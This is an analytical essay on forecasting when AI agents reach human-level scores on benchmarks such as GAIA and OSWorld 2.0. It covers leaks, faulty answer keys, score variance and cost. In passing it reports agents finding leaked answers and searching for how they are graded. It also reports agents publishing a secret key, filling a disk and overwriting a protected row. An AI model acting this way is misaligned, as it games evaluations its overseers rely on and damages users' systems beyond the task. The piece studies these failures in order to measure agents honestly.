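Multi-model systems on GAIA's official leaderboard score much higher than GPT-4.1 alone, which scored about 50% in both of Princeton's scaffolds. Steel.dev lists 87.04% for Co-Sight, a system from the Chinese company ZTE that uses Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ZTE's own model. JoinAI scored 86.71% with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and its own model.

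These systems use models of roughly the same age as Claude Opus 4 but scored about 22 points higher than its 64.85%. The question sets differ, but the mix of levels explains little of the gap, because Level 1 questions make up 32% of the public set and 31% of the hidden set, and Level 3 questions make up 16% of both. More elaborate scaffolds and repeated submissions are more likely reasons.

The gap was still wide in 2026. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 in Princeton's generalist scaffold. The best scored 79.2% on the public questions, 13 points below the human score, while the official record reached 93.36% that June.

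Princeton's figure probably understates what the newest models can do. Its *Agent* page lists GPT-5.5 at 62.8%, the same score GPT-5 achieved in the other scaffold the year before. Rabanser and colleagues stopped each GAIA question after ten minutes, whereas human checkers took an average of 17.7 minutes on Level 3 questions. They also ran OpenAI's models through an interface that OpenAI encourages developers to replace with a newer one.

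A forecaster can use either series but shouldn't switch between them. Someone who fitted a curve to Princeton's scores and then checked the forecast against the official leaderboard would find that agents had reached the human-level score earlier than the curve predicted.

### Leaked answers

The GAIA team has closed the leaderboard for the public questions, calling it "no longer informative". Copies of the answers have spread even though the team asked people not to repost them.

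Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three leaks in the generalist scaffold when agents took the GAIA benchmark. The agent's instructions pointed only to the question, but it could also open a folder containing a file with the correct answer. Attached files were in folders with "gaia-benchmark" in their names, which revealed what the test was. In many cases, the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The team removed the answers and the benchmark's name from the files and blocked common sites that host GAIA.

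Leaked answers make agents appear to reach the human score earlier than they do. An agent that can solve 85% of the questions and looks up the answers to half of the rest scores 92.5%, just above the human score. If scores rise at the pace of GAIA's official record, this makes the date appear about six months earlier.

Some of the generalist scaffold's lead in the table of models may come from leaks rather than better tools. But the same audit also found faults that lowered scores. The scaffold failed on every question with an Excel file because a software component was missing, and it let agents read files but not write them. Fixing both the leaks and the faults could therefore raise or lower a score.

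Princeton found these problems, which don't show up in a list of scores, by reading logs of what agents had done. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports eight cases in which agents found the official answers to AssistantBench, another web benchmark, on Hugging Face and arXiv. It also reports that a scaffold distributed with τ-bench, a test of customer service, included test questions among its worked examples. Princeton had to discard the results of those runs, which it had already paid for.

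The logs also recorded technical faults that lowered agents' scores, making agents appear to reach human level later than they did. On three benchmarks, agents encountered a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar problem in about 40% of the tasks they failed. If they would otherwise have completed all of those tasks, an agent that scored 70% would have scored 82%. The real effect is presumably smaller, since agents would have failed some of those tasks anyway.

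GAIA's official crossing of the human-level score is safer from leaks because it used the hidden questions. BrowseComp has no such protection against an agent that finds its answers online, and some agents search for how they will be graded. Published scores can also change. For example, Steel.dev lists 83.7% as Anthropic's revised BrowseComp score for Claude Opus 4.6. A forecasting question should specify whether it uses the first published score or the corrected one, especially when the record is close to the threshold.

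### Faulty answer keys and forecast dates

Errors in an answer key can lower or raise an agent's score. In one OSWorld task, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the scoring script also requires pickup and return at noon. In another, the user wants to zoom out a little, and the script accepts a spreadsheet that is too small to read.

Suppose a fraction *s* of the tasks rejects every answer, a fraction *l* accepts every answer, and an agent solves a share *p* of the rest. Its score is

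score = *l* + (1 − *s* − *l*)*p*.

If a share *l* of a benchmark's tasks accept wrong work and a share *s* reject correct work, the lowest possible score is *l* and the ceiling is 1 − *s*. If the faulty tenth of OSWorld's tasks all rejected correct work, the ceiling would be 90%, and if they were all too lenient, it would be 100%. The ceiling is at least as high as the best score so far, which is 93.36% on GAIA. The share of tasks that at least one agent has solved gives a better lower limit, provided that few successes were lucky guesses.

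If the errors affect people and agents equally, they don't change the date when agents pass people. If the errors capped scores at 90%, the students' 72.36% would mean they solved 80.4% of the working tasks, and an agent would have to solve the same share to match them. But a forecast still depends on the assumed ceiling.

The table shows the logit forecast for GAIA under additional ceilings. It also shows a forecast of when OSWorld scores will reach 90%, based on Agent S3's 72.6% from December 2025 and Holo3's 80.4% from April 2026.

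| Assumed ceiling | GAIA reaches 92% | OSWorld reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | November 2025 | December 2026 |
| 97% | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| 95% | March 2026 | early February 2027 |
| 94% | May 2026 | late February 2027 |
| Actual | By April 2026 | July 2026 |

If the true ceiling on OSWorld scores is 95%, assuming a ceiling of 100% makes the forecast two months too early. The error grows quickly as the true ceiling gets closer to the target. With a ceiling of 92%, scores would not reach 90% until May 2027.

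On OSWorld, agents reached 90% five months before the earliest date that had been forecast. The assumption that scores would keep rising at the pace of the previous four months was a bigger problem there than faulty tasks.

The errors in τ-bench were much worse. Another team found that 24 of its 50 airline tasks had wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, which left 26 sound tasks, or 52%. The best score on Princeton's leaderboard was 56%. Someone who assumed that the highest possible score was 100% would have concluded that agents could do only a little over half of what the benchmark tested, when they may have been solving most of the sound tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set for every model they tested. GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% on the sound tasks.

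### Repeated runs and reworded questions

Even with sound tasks and no leaks, one run gives only a rough estimate of an agent's score. Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times on every GAIA question. They turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, but results still varied, partly because of tiny differences in the arithmetic done by busy servers.

They measured consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that got the question right. The value is 1 if every run had the same result, 0.36 if one run differed from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. They then averaged it over all the questions. (An earlier version of the paper had mistakenly given 0 to every question with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were.)

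In Princeton University's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, the averages range from 0.58 to 0.84. The most accurate model, at 79.2% accuracy, is among those averaging 0.84, so its results were mixed on between 17% and 25% of the questions. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.60, with mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the questions.

These figures also show how much an overall GAIA score varies from run to run. After a correction for having only five runs, the typical variation on the 165 public questions is about 1.7 points for the most accurate model and 2.8 points for GPT-5.5. On the 301 hidden questions, an agent as consistent as the most accurate model would vary by about 1.3 points, nearly as much as the June 2026 record's 1.4-point lead over the human score.

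If a team ran such an agent five times and reported only the best result, its score would rise by about 1.5 points on average, which would make agents appear to reach human level earlier. GAIA's team lists only its best runs on the leaderboard, although it reports averages in its paper where possible.

Newer models haven't clearly solved this problem. Princeton researchers found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The overall reliability measure combines consistency, how well agents judge their own chances of being right, and how well they cope with altered conditions.

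For the altered conditions, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each question in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. The 15 models kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. The most accurate model kept 88%, which would lower its score from 79.2% to about 70%, a loss of roughly four months of progress at the pace of GAIA's official record. Some of the loss could have occurred because GPT-4o's versions left out an important detail.

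Technical faults lowered accuracy less. When the team made a fifth of tool calls run into errors such as timeouts, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy, and the other kept 62%. Changes to the format of questions and search results lowered no model's accuracy by more than 9%. Agents will therefore probably reach the human score on GAIA's carefully written questions before they match people on questions as users would type them, although the human score was also measured on the original wording.

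### Browsing tests without the live web

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. While the suspension lasts, any new browsing scores from Anthropic must come from stored copies of web pages or from outside testers.

A stored collection of web pages prevents pages from disappearing and can leave out sites that host the answers. It may also make searching easier, because it contains far fewer irrelevant pages than the live web. A BrowseComp score from such a collection could therefore be higher or lower than a live one, and it shouldn't be added to a trend line of live scores unless someone has tested the same agent both ways.

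If Anthropic publishes no new browsing scores, the public record may stall even though its models keep improving, and a question about the best score by a given date may resolve too low. Without internet access, an agent would also fail most of the OSWorld tasks that use live web data, which could lower its score by up to ten points. If the tester left those tasks out instead, the result would not be comparable with earlier ones.

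## Harder benchmarks and when agents may pass them

By June 2026 the best agents were scoring around 80% on OSWorld, and XLANG Lab released a harder successor. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 office, design, engineering and everyday tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (such as clicks and commands) per task, compared with about 30 on the original.

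The lab runs its own copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so pages don't disappear as they did in the original. But a task can change while the agent is working on it, for example when a new email arrives. The agent can also ask questions of a simulated user, which is a language model given a limited set of facts about the task.

### A reimbursement claim, step by step

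In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the user asks the agent to submit a reimbursement claim in a system called ExpenseFlow. The agent has to read a guide to the rules, which is already open, to learn which account codes to use and which documents to attach. It then collects receipts and e-tickets from Gmail and matches them with charges at the bank. Mengqi Yuan, the paper's lead author, noted in a talk about the benchmark that an Airbnb receipt in this task shows several dollar amounts, and the agent must work out which one to claim. The form also requires an ID number that appears only in an earlier claim.

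While the agent works, an email arrives that changes one of the figures. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent can't resolve alone, so it should ask the user before submitting.

Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence, but had lost exact details of the daily allowance and the attachments by the time it submitted the claim. Agents lose information like this more often than they fail at clicking or writing code. In a purchase-order task, chat messages change the budget and the permitted vendors partway through, and agents tend to keep following the old rules. GPT-5.5 also overwrote a protected spreadsheet row in that task, and Opus 4.7 missed one of the approvals.

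Agents also submit work without checking it. No model spent more than 7% of its effort recovering from and fixing mistakes. Yuan said agents often get the hardest part of a task right and then enter a simple number incorrectly because they read it hundreds of steps earlier.

### Two scores and no human one

The scoring software checks the final state of the machine against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, weighted by importance and difficulty. Epoch AI charts the share of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in June, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit. Since a completed task earns full credit, it must have averaged about 43% on the rest.

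Partial-credit scores are easy to confuse with full-completion rates. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took a score of 73% for Sai, an agent made by Simular, to mean that it could handle about three-quarters of the tasks without human help. The 73% was a partial-credit score, and Sai had fully completed 28.25% of the tasks. This mistake would greatly change a forecast. Under METR's formula, with a slope of 0.6 and 96-minute tasks, a success rate of 28.25% implies a time horizon of 33 minutes, while 73% implies five hours.

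The paper reports how long people take but gives no human success rate in its main results. Two annotators completed each task to check that it was solvable, and the lab revised or removed infeasible or ambiguous tasks. A success rate from those sessions would be close to 100% by design, so it would be a poor guide to how often other people would succeed.

People who had never seen the tasks might do much worse. If someone passed each of 27 checkpoints 99% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, they would fully complete 76% of the tasks. At 98% per checkpoint, they would complete 58%. Until somebody measures how well such people do, "human-level" on OSWorld 2.0 could mean almost any score above 50%, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold.

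### Scores since June

| System | Conditions | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab, June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Run by Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Sai | Run by Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Run by Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Run by Meta, August release | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Run by Anthropic, August release with fixes | 39.6% | 75.4% |
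| Claude Fable 5.1 | Run by Anthropic, August release with fixes | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Run by OpenAI, offline subset of August release | Not published | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1, offline set | Not published | 89.3% |

Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing AI, helped fund the benchmark and is a co-author of it, as is Simular.

The two Opus 5 rows show how much the conditions matter. Anthropic's full-completion rate is eight points above Snorkel AI's. In the time-horizon formula, that is 0.6 of a doubling, or more than two months of progress at four months per doubling. Anthropic used the August release of the tasks, with later corrections by XLANG Lab and some that Anthropic itself had proposed, and warns that its results aren't comparable with those from earlier releases. Anthropic's safeguards stopped Fable 5.1 on some tasks, which counted as zeros,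 so 41.7% may slightly understate what the model can do.

As on the original OSWorld, step limits affect scores, but much more for some models than others. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Opus 4.7 earned 20.3% partial credit with 150 steps and 49.1% with 500, while GPT-5.5 rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%. Yutori also found in September that XLANG Lab had not updated its official leaderboard since 25 June. A forecasting question that relied on that leaderboard would have missed every score after Opus 4.8's.

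### When agents may complete half the tasks

If every task takes 96 minutes and the slope is 0.6, Opus 4.8's horizon of about 20 minutes is 2.25 doublings short of what an agent needs to complete half of the tasks. Starting in late June 2026, closing that gap would take 9 months if the horizon doubles every four months and almost 16 if it doubles every seven.

| Full completion | Slope | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
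|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.25 | March 2027 | October 2027 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 4.6 | December 2027 | February 2029 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 5.9 | June 2028 | December 2029 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 3.4 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 6.8 | October 2028 | June 2030 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.3 | December 2026 | April 2027 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 2.7 | May 2027 | January 2028 |

The choice of threshold affects the forecast date more than anything else in the table. With the same slope and pace, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% delays the date by more than a year. The starting score of 20.6% has a standard error of about four points because the benchmark has only 108 tasks, which gives the March 2027 date a 95% range from the end of December 2026 to mid-July 2027.

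The formula's curve also fits these tasks poorly. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% of them, so with a slope of 0.6 the curve predicts about 29% for half-hour tasks and 8% for three-hour ones. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and neither completed any that take more than 163 minutes. According to Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page, a larger step budget doesn't help on the longest tasks. Each group has few tasks, but if the pattern is real, agents may pass 50% by getting better at short and medium tasks and then stall before 80%.

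So far, progress has been faster than either pace in the table. With a slope of 0.6, the best agent should have completed 24–27% of the tasks by early September. By then Meta had reported 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3, and Anthropic had reported 41.7% for Fable 5.1. Restarting the forecast from Muse Spark's score moves the 50% date to February 2027 at the faster pace and May 2027 at the slower one. Restarting from Fable 5.1's score moves it to November and the end of December 2026, respectively, but some of Fable 5.1's gain came from the corrected tasks.

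Agents may already have passed a 50% full-completion rate. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 89.3% with partial credit on OSWorld 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark. Fable 5.1 had averaged 62% credit on the tasks it didn't complete. If Fable 5.2 averaged 70% on such tasks, it fully completed about 64% of all tasks. If it fully completed only 50%, it must have averaged almost 79% on the rest.

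This inference comes from a different set of tasks, and the new set may be easier. GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% partial credit on OSWorld 2.0's offline subset and 79.5% on OSWorld 2.1's, although the test settings may also have differed. A published full-completion rate for Fable 5.2 would show whether the inference is correct.

### A forecast for one two-hour task

OSWorld 2.0 doesn't seem to have attracted surveys or prediction markets like those for the original. The nearest published forecast, in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), concerns a single task. It involves moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack and to Epoch AI's website, which takes a researcher about two hours. In February, Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

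The researcher gave agents a 10% chance of doing the whole job on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. From a 20-minute horizon in June 2026, the formula gives a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks in May 2027 at the faster pace and December 2027 at the slower one. The researcher's 50% date is later, but the standard is also higher, because the result had to be good enough to publish. That standard is closer to fully completing a task with many checkpoints than to succeeding on an average two-hour task in METR's set.

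### Gaia2 and newer browsing tests

Gaia2, Meta's successor to GAIA, tests whether agents can search, carry out instructions, work with other agents, and handle unclear requests, changing conditions, tool failures and deadlines. Time keeps passing while the agent thinks. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* ranks GPT-5 with high reasoning first at 42.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 second at 37.8%. It lists no human score.

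GPT-5 got 79.6% of the search tasks right but none of the tasks with time constraints. It scored 2.3% on the timed tasks with low reasoning and 5.2% with minimal reasoning, apparently because it answered sooner. The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven category scores, so an agent that fails every timed task can't score above 85.7%.

All the entries date from September 2025, so the leaderboard doesn't show how current agents perform. A rough logit-scale line through the scores of GPT-4o (7.4%) and GPT-5, plotted by release date, reaches 50% in October 2025 and 80% in July 2026. There are no newer scores to check this projection against, and the time-horizon formula can't replace it without data on how long the tasks take humans.

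The company Browser Use maintains BU Bench, a set of 100 browsing tasks on live websites that involve searching, filling in forms and reading downloaded files. Its *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 in the company's own scaffold, 12 points more than GPT-5.5, at a cost of $581 for the set. The benchmark compares models only with each other, not with people. With 100 tasks, the standard error at 80% is four points, so even a human score of 85% would be hard to tell apart from Fable 5's. WANDR, a newer web-research test, also separates the latest models, and Journal du Net lists 82.1% for Fable 5.2 and 72.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 under a lenient marking rule.

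OS-Omni is a better candidate for a question about human-level performance because its creators compared agents with people. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) says that agents still fell well short of people on long tasks and when moving between platforms, including the web.

Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of professional work, with more than 1,000 tasks from 55 fields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* reports that only about a third of the exam's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software. The exam's headline scores are also based on partial credit. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a set of 122 tasks. Fable's score excluded nine of them because another model had taken over from Fable,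 but full marks on all nine wouldn't have closed the gap.

### How users judge agents

Agents may do worse on tasks people actually want done than on those benchmark designers choose. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users write their own tasks. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical virtual computers. The user watched recordings of both, judged whether each had succeeded and chose the better one. After filtering, there were 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents.

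Users judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 52.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 52.0%, and CoAct-1 41.8%, although CoAct-1 had beaten both Claude models on OSWorld by more than 16 points. CoAct-1 can write code and call other programs as well as click. Wang and colleagues found that agents of this kind often chose the wrong tool or misused it on users' tasks, even though the same tools helped them on benchmarks.

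The reversal isn't certain, because CoAct-1 had only 110 votes and its gap to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about two standard errors. The agents are also from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date. Still, a forecaster who used OSWorld scores to predict which of these agents people would find most useful would have been wrong. When two agents did about equally well, users preferred the one that corrected its mistakes or asked sensible questions. OSWorld's scoring scripts don't measure either behavior.

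An agent can also complete a task successfully while causing damage that the result doesn't show. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent pushed a project to a code-sharing site and published a secret access key along with it. Another filled nearly all the remaining disk space with downloaded audio files. In about a third of their attempts, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface a user would see. An employer would want to know about such behavior before giving an agent access to company accounts.

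### Cost, speed and unfinished work

Agents used to be slower than people. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few. OpenAI now reports that, in a simulation of response times, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, less than half the human median.

The cost of each completed task depends on how many attempts succeed. At $30 an hour, a person would charge $48 for 96 minutes of work. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or $350 per fully completed task. Sai cost $15.70 per attempt, or $56 per completed task, already close to the person's price. But someone still has to check which attempts succeeded, and that could take much of the time the agent saved.

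The same problem appears in legal work. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 1,235 tasks from the Legal Agent Benchmark, which imitates the assignments a law firm partner gives a junior lawyer. The model met 90.8% of the grading criteria on average but met all of them on only 19.1% of the tasks. The typical task has 56 criteria, so a document that meets most of them might still contain five errors that the partner would have to find.

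### Parity without much economic effect

GDPval is the clearest case so far of agents matching professionals on a test without an obvious effect on the economy. OpenAI built it with hundreds of experts, using realistic tasks from a wide range of US jobs. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5.2 reached parity with those experts soon after the test came out, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI's explanation is that benchmarks need tidy tasks with clear endings so that researchers can run them quickly and often, while much real work is messy and open-ended.

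One reply is that companies take time to adopt even capable agents. A company has to buy the software, give it access to files and accounts, decide who is responsible for mistakes and reorganize work around it, which can take years. The newsletter appeared in early February 2026, about two months after GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. We would expect muted effects that soon even if agents could do every GDPval task perfectly, so they are weak evidence against the test.

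Epoch AI's own trial is better evidence because slow adoption can't explain its results. The researcher already used AI heavily and wanted the agents to succeed, but the agents failed at all three jobs: the two-hour publishing task, an article and an interactive website. The trial was small, with 30 to 60 minutes of effort per job, and more elicitation might have helped. The models are also several generations old by now, so repeating the three jobs with Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would be a quick way to see how much of the gap was due to ability.

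Success at all three wouldn't mean that an agent could replace the researcher, who expects to spend the time saved on other work that agents still do badly. In Epoch AI's example, if a model learns to write better podcast questions than the staff, the staff's job becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Agents could therefore pass one human score after another while employment in a field changes slowly, and a forecast of when they pass those scores would not predict when the jobs change.
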